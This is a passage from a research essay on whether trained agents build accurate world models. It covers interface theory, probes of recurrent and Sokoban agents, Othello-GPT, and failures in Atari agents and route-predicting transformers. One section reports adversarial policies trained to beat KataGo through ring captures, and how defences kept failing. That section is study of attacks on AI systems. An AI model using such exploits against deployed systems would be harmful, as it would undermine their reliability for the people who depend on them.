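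A change of goal can make the two robots behave differently. Suppose they now carry books, and their operators set the penalty for a fall at 40 points for both. The first robot expects to lose 4 points by crossing and the second expects to lose 20, so if the shortcut saves 10 points, only the first will take it. But the false belief affects behavior here only because both robots adopt the same penalty. If the second robot automatically treated any penalty for falling as a fifth of its stated size, it would count 40 as 8, expect to lose 4, and still behave like the first.

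New evidence can also make the two robots choose differently. Suppose both see a warning sign that is nine times as likely to be there if they are going to fall as if they aren't. The first robot's probability of a fall rises to 0.5 and its expected loss to 50 points. The second robot's probability rises to 0.9, but its expected loss rises to only 18. If the shortcut saves 30 points, the first robot turns back and the second carries on. They differ because the second robot has rescaled only the loss from a fall. If it had also rescaled the shortcut's value with and without a fall, as the formula requires, the two robots would make the same choice after any warning. Bayes' rule would multiply both sets of probabilities by the same likelihoods, so the distortion would still cancel.

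Economists call this the problem of *state-dependent utility*. Savage's theorem avoids it by assuming that a prize is worth the same in every state. Robert Aumann objected to this assumption in a 1971 letter to Savage, with the example of a man whose wife needs a dangerous operation. The man might rather bet on her survival than on a coin toss, but only because money would mean nothing to him if she died. His bets would then be a poor guide to how likely he thinks she is to survive. Jacques Drèze, Edi Karni and others later looked for ways to separate belief from utility, which requires more than observing choices among ordinary bets.

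For a trained system, the ambiguity affects which fault its developers try to fix. The second robot needs better information about floors if its belief is wrong, and a different objective if its current one doesn't penalize breaking glass. The theorem on broad competence avoids this ambiguity by measuring success in the environment rather than by the agent's own utilities, but this requires many goals.

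### Fitness beats truth

Natural selection also rewards results rather than accuracy, and scientists disagree about whether it produces accurate perception. Many vision researchers assume it does, because accurate perception is useful. In their *interface theory of perception*, the psychologist Donald Hoffman and his colleagues instead compare perception to a computer desktop, whose icons help people use the machine without resembling anything inside it. *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, by Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, supports this theory with a theorem.

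In the model, the world has a set of possible states, each with a prior probability and a fitness payoff. An organism can't see the state directly but receives one of a limited number of percepts. It knows the payoffs, the priors and how states produce percepts. To choose between percepts, such as those of two things it might eat, it can follow one of two strategies. "Truth" finds the most probable state behind each percept and picks the percept whose most probable state has the highest payoff. "Fitness-only" averages the payoffs over all the states that could have produced each percept and picks the percept with the highest average.

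Prakash and colleagues give an example with three foods and two percepts:

| Food | Payoff | Probability given percept 1 | Probability given percept 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 1/13 | 1/5 |
| Second | 4 | 9/13 | 1/5 |
| Third | 3 | 3/13 | 3/5 |
| **Average payoff** | | **5** | **6.6** |

A Truth organism interprets percept 1 as the second food and percept 2 as the third, so it chooses percept 1 and gets 5 on average. A Fitness-only organism chooses percept 2, because that percept might come from the rare and very nourishing first food, and gets 6.6 on average. In a large population, Fitness-only organisms would drive Truth organisms to extinction.

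Fitness-only by definition picks the percept with the highest average payoff, so its first choice can never average less than the other strategy's. According to the theorem, fitness-only strictly dominates with a probability of at least $(n-3)/(n-1)$ across all possible payoffs and priors, where $n$ is the number of percepts. That is a third for four percepts and 98 per cent for 100. The formula comes from counting how often the two strategies would have the same first choice if their choices were unrelated. But their choices are related, because both strategies use the same payoffs and probabilities. For instance, if each percept could come from only one state, their first choices would always match.

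A bigger problem is that the theorem compares Fitness-only, which uses the full probability distribution over the true states of the world, with Truth, which keeps only its best guess. Truth loses for the same reason as an agent that stores only its best guess in the tiger problem, so its loss is not an argument against tracking evidence.

Prakash and colleagues could reply that a Fitness-only organism doesn't need to calculate anything, because evolution could give it the numbers 5 and 6.6, one for each percept. Nothing inside it would then represent the foods. This is a better argument for the interface theory, but it depends on the payoffs staying the same. Suppose the organism has eaten so much of the first food that another helping is worth only 2. The averages are now 3.6 for percept 1 and 3.0 for percept 2, so an organism with the old numbers wrongly chooses percept 2. One that still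 has the probabilities can work out the new averages.

Prakash and colleagues consider changing payoffs and argue that the theorem holds at every moment, because both strategies face the same payoffs at that moment. But this assumes that the Fitness-only organism always has up-to-date averages, which it can get only from the probabilities or from a separate set of stored numbers for every situation.

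### Many goals and one perceptual system

In *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022) centre their reply on changing goals. They imagine a frog whose eggs hatch only in moderately salty water. If the frog only laid eggs, it could do well by seeing every pool as good or bad, with very salty and very fresh pools looking the same. But if it also eats larvae that live in fresh water, it needs to tell the very fresh pools from the very salty ones.

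Berke and colleagues tested the idea by simulating evolution. A resource came in 11 amounts, and each agent saw every amount as either red or green. They counted an agent's perception as accurate if each colour covered one unbroken range, such as red for 1 to 5 and green for 6 to 11. Only about 1 per cent of the possible colourings qualify. In each generation, 1,000 agents made 100 choices, and those with higher total payoffs had more offspring, with occasional mutations. None of the payoff functions steadily rose or fell with the amount, because that would have favoured accurate perception even with one goal.

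Accurate perception was the most common type at the end of 8 per cent of runs with one payoff function, 12 per cent with five, more than half with 200, and 97 per cent with 2,000. Fewer payoff functions were enough when they differed more. In a second experiment with two payoff functions, accurate perception won in 10 per cent of runs when the functions were nearly identical, 91 per cent when they overlapped by half, and every run when they overlapped by about a tenth.

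"Accurate" is a modest standard here, since most of the winning agents could only distinguish large amounts from small ones. The result also requires an agent to keep the same colouring whatever its current goal. If the frog's eyes could change between laying and feeding, it could have a different distorted view for each. Berke and colleagues think human perception is largely fixed across goals, which is disputed. A neural network's processing needn't be fixed if it receives its goal as an input, because it can then process the same observation differently for each goal. But an agent that has to store evidence before it knows its goal must, like the frog, use one representation for every goal, which is why Wentworth's theorem requires the evidence to be stored first.

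Hoffman and a colleague had written in 2012 that they saw no principled reason why more goals should make perception more accurate, but that the question would stay open until someone had a mathematical model. Dalla Riva, in *Between Interface and Truth*, supplies one. An organism with fixed perception has to estimate the payoff of the current state in a variety of tasks. Dalla Riva proves that it can give two states the same percept at no cost if and only if their payoffs are the same in every task, leaving aside tasks with zero probability. Otherwise, if the two states have probabilities $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ and share a percept with no others, merging them adds an average squared error of

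$$\frac{\pi_1\pi_2}{\pi_1+\pi_2}\times(\text{average squared difference between their payoffs})$$

For example, suppose two kinds of floor each occur on 10 per cent of days and their payoffs differ by 10 points. Merging them reduces reward by 5 points if they differ in every task, but by only 0.05 if they differ in one task in 100. The pressure to tell them apart remains but is a hundred times weaker. An organism with too few percepts for all the distinctions it needs should first give up the ones that add least to its reward.

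This result allows the kind of distortion that Hoffman's group describes when there is a single task, and leads to the kind of accuracy that Berke and colleagues found when there are many. It closely resembles value equivalence, with payoffs in place of value functions. In both cases, error is limited by how many different demands the same representation has to meet and how much each demand counts. Angelucci et al. reach a similar conclusion in *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception*, using a model in which the environment changes. In that model, detecting information that seems useless at the time raises fitness, up to a point.

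### Unequal costs of error

Even for an organism with many goals, a mistake in one direction can be much worse than a mistake in the other. Suppose a robot loses 100 points if it falls and 5 if it takes a detour. It should take the detour whenever the probability of a fall is above 5 per cent, so it will avoid many floors that are almost certainly safe. A robot with perfectly calibrated beliefs would behave this way, even though an observer might conclude that it exaggerates the danger.

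This distinction is central to McKay and Dennett's (2009) *The evolution of misbelief*, which looks for false beliefs that evolution has favoured. To qualify, a belief must have been systematically useful in the evolutionary past, and useful in itself rather than a by-product of something else useful. It must also be an actual false belief, not just a cautious way of acting. Of the candidates they survey, only positive illusions, such as an inflated opinion of one's own abilities, meet their criteria.

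Wilson and Lynn (2010), who criticise McKay and Dennett, argue that useful belief systems rely heavily on false beliefs but that positive illusions are a weak example. McKay and Dennett report in *Evolving beliefs*, their reply to commentators, that Haselton and Buss, and separately Johnson, think holding a false belief may produce the right behaviour more effectively than a cautious policy does. That could be true of an organism that can't easily adjust how it acts on a belief. A false belief can also have effects that caution lacks, as when overconfidence makes someone look more confident to others.

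McKay and Dennett also imagine an alarm clock that secretly sets itself ten minutes fast to get its owner out of bed. The trick would stop working once the owner noticed and began to subtract ten minutes. A false belief is vulnerable in the same way in any system that can compare its predictions with what happens.

False beliefs also do more harm as more decisions depend on them. Suppose the true probability of a fall is 10 per cent, and the robot should call a cleaner only if the probability is above 40 per cent. A robot that believes the probability is 50 per cent will rightly take the detour, but it will also call a cleaner unnecessarily. A robot that believes the correct figure and applies a separate threshold to each decision gets both right.

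## What researchers find inside trained game-playing and navigation agents

Researchers have looked inside trained networks to find out whether ordinary training produces agents like those in the theorems. They have found belief states, maps and plans that the networks were not explicitly trained to form. However, some of this structure was also present in networks with random weights, and some may have come from the probes.

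### Belief states in the memory of recurrent networks

A *recurrent network* keeps a list of numbers as its memory and updates it after every observation. In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (2022), Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst trained such networks in environments where the correct belief state could be calculated or closely approximated. They trained the networks only to estimate the value of each action, without any reference to belief states. At intervals during training, they estimated the *mutual information* between the memory and the belief state, which is the number of bits that one reveals about the other.

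The simplest environment was a T-shaped maze. The agent learns at the start whether the treasure is up or down at the far end, then walks along a corridor of length 50 and must turn toward the treasure. There are 102 combinations of position and treasure location, so a memory that always identified the true state would carry log₂ 102, or 6.67 bits. Reward and mutual information both rose during training, with a correlation of 0.82. No network earned the maximum reward with less than 5 bits, and the best ones reached about 6.5. The correlations were weaker, between 0.53 and 0.60, in a longer maze, in a maze where the agent sometimes moved at random, and in two versions of a mountain walk with noisy altitude readings.

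The treasure's location accounts for only one of the 6.67 bits. The rest describe the agent's position in the corridor, which affects the value of its actions because later rewards count for less. The maze discounts rewards by 2 per cent per step, so a 4-point treasure is worth about 1.5 points from 50 steps away. Estimating values can therefore require more information than choosing the best action does, as Lambrechts and colleagues also point out.

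They then added variables that drifted at random and had no effect on the reward, and gave the agent noisy readings of them. As training went on, the memory carried more information about the maze and less about the irrelevant variables. Both trends continued long after the agent had found the best policy. But with four such variables, the memory still carried more bits about them than about the maze, because there was much more to know about them.

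Mutual information measures any dependence between two quantities, however complicated. A complete transcript of the agent's observations and actions would get the highest possible score, even though making it involves no calculation of probabilities. The results show that the activations contain enough information to compute a belief state, but not that the network computes one. The correlation between mutual information and reward also doesn't show that the network uses this information, since training could increase each separately.

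### What an untrained network already contains

A probe that can only add up weighted activations does less of the computation itself than a more complex probe. Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, used this kind of probe on recurrent networks trained to predict future reward. The tasks came from experiments on mice. The mouse smells an odour and gets a drink 1.2 to 2.8 seconds later, but in one version of the task no drink comes in one trial out of ten. In that version, the longer the mouse waits, the more likely it is that no drink is coming.

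The correct belief state in this task is a distribution over 25 hidden states, whereas the networks learned to output a single number, the expected future reward. After training, the probe explained 67 per cent of the variation in the belief state, and 61 per cent in the version where the drink always arrived. But it had already explained 41 and 38 per cent, respectively, in the same networks before training.

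Random networks do so well because each odour or drink sets off a response that fades over time. Even random activity therefore carries a rough record of what happened and how long ago, which a trained probe can use to estimate the belief state. Hennig and colleagues found that an untrained network with suitable random weights, when they fitted only its final readout, could estimate future reward nearly as well as a trained one. A probe's score means little without a comparison to an untrained network, since much of what the probe finds may not come from training.

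Trained and untrained networks differed more reliably in how their activity changed over time. If no drink has arrived after 2.8 seconds, the trial has none and the next event will be another odour. In networks trained with missing drinks, the activity returned to its waiting state at about the right moment. It took longer in every network trained without missing drinks. This is evidence about updating as well as encoding, because it shows how the activations change when an expected event doesn't happen.

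The networks did not need a full belief state to predict reward well. A network with only two units predicted reward about as well as a model given the exact belief state, but a probe could recover much less of the belief state from it. Larger networks had more belief-like activity but were not noticeably better at the task. This fits the theory of value equivalence, since predicting a single number leaves most of the belief state unconstrained.

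### Working out which task it is

In *meta-training*, researchers train a network on many short tasks and clear its memory between them. Its weights stay fixed within each task, so it can adapt only through its memory. For example, each task might offer two slot machines with unknown chances of paying out. An ideal player would update its estimate of a machine's chance of paying out after each pull, and need to remember only the number of wins and losses on each machine.

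Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, compared meta-trained networks with ideal Bayesian agents on 14 tasks simple enough to solve exactly. Four were slot-machine tasks trained on reward, and ten were prediction tasks. The networks' behaviour was virtually indistinguishable from the ideal agents'. To test whether the internal states also matched, the researchers trained a small network to translate one agent's memory into the other's, and checked whether the translated memory led to the same outputs.

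Translation from the trained network to the Bayesian agent worked well, but translation in the other direction often didn't. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the networks store more than they need. For example, a network may store the order of a series of coin tosses as well as the number of heads and tails, and the order can't be recovered from the counts. Training doesn't discourage this, so the networks don't necessarily meet Wentworth's requirement of minimal memory.

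In the slot-machine tasks, the memories of untrained networks often matched those of the Bayesian agents about as closely as the memories of trained networks did. An untrained network tends to produce a different pattern of activity for every history, so it records the whole history, but it has not learned to use that record to make good choices. A match in memory is therefore informative only when the outputs match too.

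Alver and Precup (2021), in *What Is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, gave an agent ten pulls on two slot machines, one that always paid and one that never did. They cleared a second agent's memory after every pull but told it, from the second pull on, which machine paid. Both agents averaged 9.5 wins, from one guess followed by nine correct choices. Alver and Precup conclude that the first agent's memory serves as a belief about which task it is in. This is plausible, but one pull reveals which machine pays, so a single bit of memory is enough. The test can't show whether the agent would weigh uncertain evidence correctly.

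### Maps in the memory of blind agents

Navigation in unfamiliar buildings requires a longer memory. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents to reach a given point in simulated copies of real houses. The agents received the goal's position and could sense their own movement, but they couldn't see and had no collision sensor. They were rewarded only for getting closer to the goal and reaching it, and no part of the network was designed to hold a map.

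The agents reached the goal 95 per cent of the time in houses they had never been in. Their path efficiency, a score that compares each successful route with the shortest one and counts failures as zero, was 63 per cent. A hand-written rule that headed for the goal and followed any wall in the way scored 46 per cent, even with perfect advice about whether to turn left or right at each wall. Without memory, the agents almost never succeeded, and their performance improved with longer memory, up to about 1,000 steps. An agent trained in only one house, with fixed coordinates, memorised the routes and always succeeded there but always failed in other houses.

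To find out what the memory contained, the researchers waited until an agent had reached its goal, then copied its memory into a second blind agent at the starting point with the same goal. The second agent's path efficiency was 85 per cent, because it cut out the first agent's detours. It did equally well going from the goal back to the start. Second agents that began with an empty memory, or with one produced by an untrained network, scored about 13 points lower. The useful content of the memory therefore added about 13 points, rather than the 22 that separate the first agent from the second.

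The transplant is stronger evidence than a probe in one respect, because the second agent has to use the information to find a shorter route. But the researchers had trained the second agent to use such memories, so the result shows that a network can navigate by the information in the first agent's memory without showing that the first agent did.

Wijmans and colleagues also trained a separate network, a decoder, to draw a floor plan from the agent's memory. To score each plan, they divided the area where the predicted and true free space overlapped by the total area that either covered. The score averaged 32.5 per cent for trained agents and 12.5 per cent for untrained ones. Some drawings included walls the agent had never touched. If the agent had followed one wall, for instance, the decoder often added another parallel to it, as in a corridor. The decoder could have learned this from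 other houses, so part of the map may exist only in the decoder. The comparison with untrained agents partly allows for this, because their decoder could also learn how houses are usually laid out.

The maps were also selective, with less accurate information about where the agent had been during a detour than about the rest of its route. The researchers found no conclusive evidence of such maps in agents with depth cameras, even though these agents had strictly more information. Wijmans and colleagues suggest that sight makes simpler solutions available. An agent that can see a wall doesn't have to remember it, which fits Brooks's view of the world as its own model.

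### Plans in an agent trained without a model

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a grid and onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The player can see the whole board and nothing happens by chance, so there is no hidden state to estimate. A good player does need to foresee the results of its moves.

In 2019, Guez and colleagues introduced a recurrent network that became very good at Sokoban through reward alone. It had no built-in model or search procedure, but it solved more levels when given extra time to compute before moving, as a planner would. Bush, Chung and colleagues looked for plans inside a network of this design in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025). For each square, they trained probes to predict from which direction the agent would next step onto it, and in which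 direction the agent would next push a box off it, if at all.

The network's activations have the same layout as the board, so each probe needed to read only the activations for one square. Probes given the board itself did far worse, which makes it unlikely that the probes on the activations were computing the future moves themselves. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps before its first move, the probes' predictions became more accurate with each round of computation. During training, the agent started to benefit from extra time at about the same stage as these representations formed.

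The agent might still have ignored this information. To test that, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short one. They changed the activations along the short route to mean "never", according to the probe, and those at the start of the long route to mean the direction of that route. The intervention counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a baseline, they repeated it with random changes of similar size:

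| Layer of the network | Agent's route, probe | Agent's route, random | Box's route, probe | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probe's directions clearly have the intended effect. But random changes also worked about 30 per cent of the time in most cases, and their success rates varied widely between random choices. This baseline makes a success rate of 56 per cent much less impressive.

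*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains how a network of the same design makes its plans. The researchers could read these plans without a probe. The network's memory consists of channels that each hold one number for every square. In some, called path channels, a high number means that a box on that square will be pushed in a particular direction. The weights connecting these channels extend a path one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along the path and erase it so another can replace it.

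These weights contain part of a transition model, since they encode which square a push leads to and which pushes are impossible. The researchers could therefore read some of the dynamics directly from the network rather than infer them from its choices. They confirmed their reading by multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4. The network, trained only on 10 × 10 boards, could then solve a level on a 40 × 40 board.

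To check whether the network relied on the path channels, Taufeeque and colleagues repeatedly erased what those channels had stored from earlier steps. The solve rate fell by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent when they did the same to the remaining channels. There are 59 path channels and 37 others, but erasing only 37 of the path channels, chosen at random, still reduced the solve rate by 41.3 per cent.

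The researchers also tried to make the agent choose a different next move, either by changing the path channels directly or by making changes based on probes. For the channels that describe the agent's own path, direct changes succeeded 53 per cent of the time and probe-based changes 21 per cent. For boxes, the figures were 86 and 82 per cent. The probes had also given weight to channels that were merely correlated with the plan, and changing those had little effect.

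The low figures for the agent's own path don't necessarily conflict with the success rates above 90 per cent in the earlier study. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that these channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and their test also included moves when it was pushing one. In the earlier study's levels, the agent had to walk to the boxes before it could push any.

The numbers in the network's path channels also don't reflect the length of a path, even though each step reduces the reward by 0.1 points. The network usually chooses shorter paths anyway, because they connect a box to its target sooner and then suppress competing paths. The researchers were able to exploit this to make the network take the longer of two paths. The mechanism works in ordinary levels, so training does not favor replacing it with an explicit estimate of length.

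Richens and colleagues have a more general objection to intervention tests, which change an agent's activations and check that it acts as if the world had changed too. By the theorem of Richens and Everitt, only an agent with a causal model could do this across a wide enough range of changes. Assuming that an agent does this in order to show that it has a world model is therefore circular.

The circularity objection is weaker when researchers measure the consistency instead of assuming it. Many interventions on the Sokoban networks failed, and the published results include those failures. The researchers also conclude only that particular activations guide the choice of route and that particular weights extend a path. The risk of circularity returns if someone generalises from a few hundred levels to every possible change to the network's representation of the board.

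Sokoban is less informative about evidence tracking because the agent sees the whole board. Bush and colleagues give examples of the agent planning in levels where walls appear and disappear, which never happened in training. These individual examples suggest that the plan depends on the current board and isn't fixed at the start, but they don't measure how reliably the agent adapts.

### Networks trained only to predict

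Some of the best-known evidence for implicit world models comes from *sequence predictors*, networks trained to predict what comes next rather than to reach goals. A predictor's score depends on its probabilities at every step, so any clue about the hidden state can improve it, whereas an agent trained on reward doesn't benefit in this way from clues that don't affect its actions. Studies of predictors can therefore show that networks can learn world models without explicit training to do so, but not that pursuing a goal makes them learn one.

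The standard example is Othello-GPT, which Li, Hopkins and colleagues describe in *Emergent World Representations* (2023). They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on lists of moves from the board game Othello. It learned to predict legal moves, not to win, and it never saw a board. The researchers could still use probes to read the contents of each square from its activations, with an error rate of about 2 per cent, compared with about 26 per cent for a network with random weights. When they changed the encoded board, the predicted moves changed to moves legal on the altered board, even for positions that no real game could reach.

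Those probes were small neural networks. Simpler probes, which only added up weighted activations, had failed to find the board. Later that year, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg traced this failure to the labels, which marked discs as black or white, whereas the network encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. Simple probes trained on that distinction worked almost perfectly. The neural-network probes had apparently been converting between the two descriptions.

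The later dispute is about how the network works out the state of the board. In Othello, a move flips every line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and this rule is the same everywhere on the board. In a 2024 report, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, Adam Karvonen, Can Rager and others found many separate rules in the network instead. A rule might apply only when the last move was on a particular square and two particular neighbouring squares are occupied. They couldn't rule out that the network also contains a single general procedure, but their best guess was that it doesn't.

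Both sides can be right, because Othello-GPT encodes and uses the current state of the board but may update it with a patchwork of local rules. The doubt is about its model of the dynamics rather than its estimate of the state. A patchwork can be accurate in nearly all ordinary games and still go wrong in unusual positions, and some sequence predictors do fail tests designed to expose such errors.

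The moves in an Othello game determine the board, so Othello-GPT can track it without probabilities. In 2024, Shai and colleagues tested transformers on sequences where the hidden state remains uncertain. A process moved at random between hidden states and emitted a symbol at each step, and the network learned to predict the next symbol. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) describes their result, which was that simple probes could recover the correct belief state from the activations at every step.

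*Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) explains why simple probes are suitable for this. The probability of any future event $E$, given the history $h$, is a weighted sum of the probabilities in the belief state:

$$P(E \mid h) = \sum_s b(s)\,P(E \mid s)$$

If a network stores the belief state, or a simple rescaling of it, we can compute all its predictions as weighted sums of its activations. But the argument assumes that the network stores the belief state. A network that needs to make just a few predictions could store only those, as the two-unit networks did with expected reward.

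Transformers can't simply apply Bayes' rule to one observation after another, because each layer processes the whole sequence at once. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) proposes that attention, which combines information from earlier positions, carries out a restricted form of belief updating that fits this design.

All of these sequences were artificial. Jerpelea moved closer to real language by hiding a variable in ordinary-looking text. A language model wrote the text while an intervention nudged its activations in one of eight directions. The active direction usually stayed the same for about 20 tokens, or pieces of words, then changed to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a much smaller model from scratch to predict the text, with no information about the directions. Jerpelea knew exactly how the text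 had been produced, and so could calculate the correct belief about the active direction at every token.

A probe on the small model explained 49 per cent of the variation in that belief. It identified the active direction correctly 58 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for an ideal observer that also had access to the model that wrote the text. Another small model was trained on text that jumped between the eight directions in no particular order, and its probe still explained 41 per cent on the original text. So most of the first model's score came from detecting the direction in recent words, and only about 8 percentage points came from having learned how the directions follow one another. The two models did equally well on the part of each document before the first change of direction, where having learned this doesn't help.

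Jerpelea also came close to a false positive. The average activations for the eight directions formed a ring in the correct order, as if the model had learned their arrangement. But traces of the previous direction, which is always a neighbour of the current one, remain in the activations for a while after each change, and these alone could produce a ring. When Jerpelea used only text from before the first change, the obvious ring disappeared, but a more specific search still found one that accounted for 38 per cent of the variation between the averages. Out of 2,520 possible orders of the eight directions, the true order fitted best, while in the comparison models it fitted no better than a typical wrong order.

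## Capable systems with weak or wrong models of their environment

A system can be far better than people at a task and still misjudge situations that an amateur would get right. Researchers have found such errors in programs that play Go and Atari games, and related ones in networks that give taxi directions and predict the orbits of planets. They found most of the errors when they changed a condition that had stayed the same throughout training.

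### Encircled groups in Go

KataGo is a Go program that plays better than the best humans. It uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate the chance of winning, then searches possible continuations before it moves. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an opponent trained solely to beat KataGo. This adversary won 97 per cent of games when KataGo searched about 4,000 positions per move. It still won 36 games out of 50 when KataGo searched ten million, which takes more than an hour per move even on high-end home computers. The adversary nevertheless loses to human amateurs.

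A Go player captures a connected group of stones by occupying all the empty points next to it. The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captures the ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the strategy from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90 per cent of the time without a computer's help.

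KataGo receives the whole board as input, and its search follows the rules of Go, so it has the right state and the right transition model. The error is in its estimate of a position's value, which it can't calculate exactly in the middle of a game. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and its estimates are much more accurate in those games, but large rings of stones are rare in them.

In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu suggests that KataGo's network relies on rules of thumb that work for ordinary groups. A group is normally safe if it has two *eyes*, separate empty spaces inside it. Roughly, an eye doesn't count if the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonal to it. This rule can fail when the group loops back on itself. Wu adds that nobody is entirely sure why networks misjudge such groups.

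KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with rings. The original adversary then almost never won, but Wang and colleagues trained it further and it began winning again. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two other defences. In one, an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other for nine rounds. In the other, a new program used a vision transformer instead of KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board mostly through small neighbourhoods and might therefore have trouble with large rings. Ring attacks still worked against every defence:

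| Defence | Positions searched per move | Games won by a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,096 | 97% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2023 version | 4,096 | 47% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

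The attackers had different amounts of training, so comparing the rows doesn't show which defence is best. In the nine-round experiment, each defender learned to win more than 95 per cent of its games against the attacker it had trained against, given enough search. The next attacker usually won by changing the size of the ring or the stones inside it, which makes little difference to a human defender. Training had corrected the network's evaluation of particular rings but hadn't taught it to evaluate rings in general. Wu reports that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but describes the underlying problem as "still unsolved".

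### Playing Pong by watching the opponent

In the Atari game Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth. The computer-controlled opponent moves up when the ball is above its paddle and down when the ball is below, so its height on the screen closely follows the ball's. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) discusses agents that learned to judge the ball's height from the opponent's paddle. This works well in ordinary Pong, so reward doesn't correct it. If the opponent is hidden or moves differently, the agents play worse, although they can see the ball as clearly as before.

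Changing the opponent's movement in Pong while leaving the ball alone reveals that the agent relies on the opponent's movement. A popular method of explaining an agent's choices, which highlights the parts of the screen that influence them, doesn't make this clear. It highlights the ball and both paddles, so most people would assume that the agent is following the ball.

Blüml and colleagues applied the same idea to other games by altering values in the games' memory. They stopped all the cars in Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a road, and removed the monkeys and falling coconuts from Kangaroo. About 130 people each practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then played both the original and an altered version. Average human scores were higher on the altered version in 13 of the games. The agents, which had trained on 200 million frames of each original game, mostly did worse on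 the altered versions. IMPALA, the most robust of the standard deep-learning agents, lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15 games.

These results are less specific than the one for Pong. An agent that has seen only moving cars is shown a new kind of image when the cars are parked, whereas people already know what a parked car is. A lower score shows that the agent's skill depends on details of the original game, but not that it had a particular false belief about cars. IMPALA still scored above expert humans on average across a larger set of altered games, so "failure" here means a large drop from a very high level.

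When agents received a list of objects and their positions instead of raw pixels, changes of colour hardly affected them, but most changes to how a game worked still did. This isn't surprising, since the list for Pong includes the opponent's paddle as well as the ball and doesn't mark the ball as more important. All the agents tested were model-free, so the results don't show whether an agent that learns an explicit model and plans with it would do better.

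### Good directions from an impossible map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn routes through Manhattan. Each route started with an origin and a destination, and the networks learned to predict the next turn without being given a map. One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes computed with some noise added to the street lengths, and a third from random walks. For new pairs of origins and destinations, all three produced valid routes between 96 and 99 per cent of the time. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest one 97 per cent of the time.

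Nearly all of the networks' next turns were legal, but that is a weak test of whether they represent the streets accurately. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until every column is full. A model that always gives each column the same probability represents nothing about the board, but its moves are legal in more than 99 per cent of positions because columns rarely fill up before the end of the game.

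They therefore tested longer sequences of turns. If two rides with the same destination have reached the same intersection, the same continuations are legal for both, and a *compression* test checks whether the network agrees. If two rides are at different intersections or have different destinations, some continuations are legal for only one of them, and a *distinction* test checks whether the network can tell which. The researchers also forced detours by sometimes replacing the network's choice with whichever legal turn it considered least likely, always leaving a possible route to the destination:

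| | Shortest routes | Noisy shortest routes | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression score (out of 1) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction score (recall, out of 1) | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid rides with no detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid rides, 1% chance of a detour per turn | 66% | 64% | 100% |
| Valid rides, 10% chance | 6% | 4% | 100% |
| Valid rides, 75% chance | 0% | 0% | 51% |

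The shortest routes in the training data average about 40 turns, so with a 1 per cent chance of a detour at each turn, about a third of rides would include at least one. The share of valid rides also fell by about a third, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make a ride invalid.

Vafa and colleagues then tried to draw the map implied by each network's routes. Even for the network trained on random walks, the map had streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over each other. When they added random mistakes to correct routes at the same rate as the network's, the map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one, so they concluded that the network's map was incoherent.

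Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk network's activations and found that its map was mostly right. They could identify the taxi's current intersection with at least 90 per cent accuracy for 99.6 per cent of intersections. For 89 per cent of legal moves, they could recover where the move led. When they changed the encoded position to a different intersection near the destination, the network chose the correct turn for the new position 93 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent when they substituted random intersections.

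The network's main problem was losing track of where it was. Its representations of thousands of intersections overlap, and on long rides far from the destination, the signal for the correct intersection weakens until the signal for another can exceed it. The network then makes a turn that would be legal somewhere else. The training rides rarely included such situations, since they typically started 9 moves from the destination, compared with 32 in the test that produced the strange map. Random mistakes were a poor comparison because the network's mistakes cluster in particular situations.

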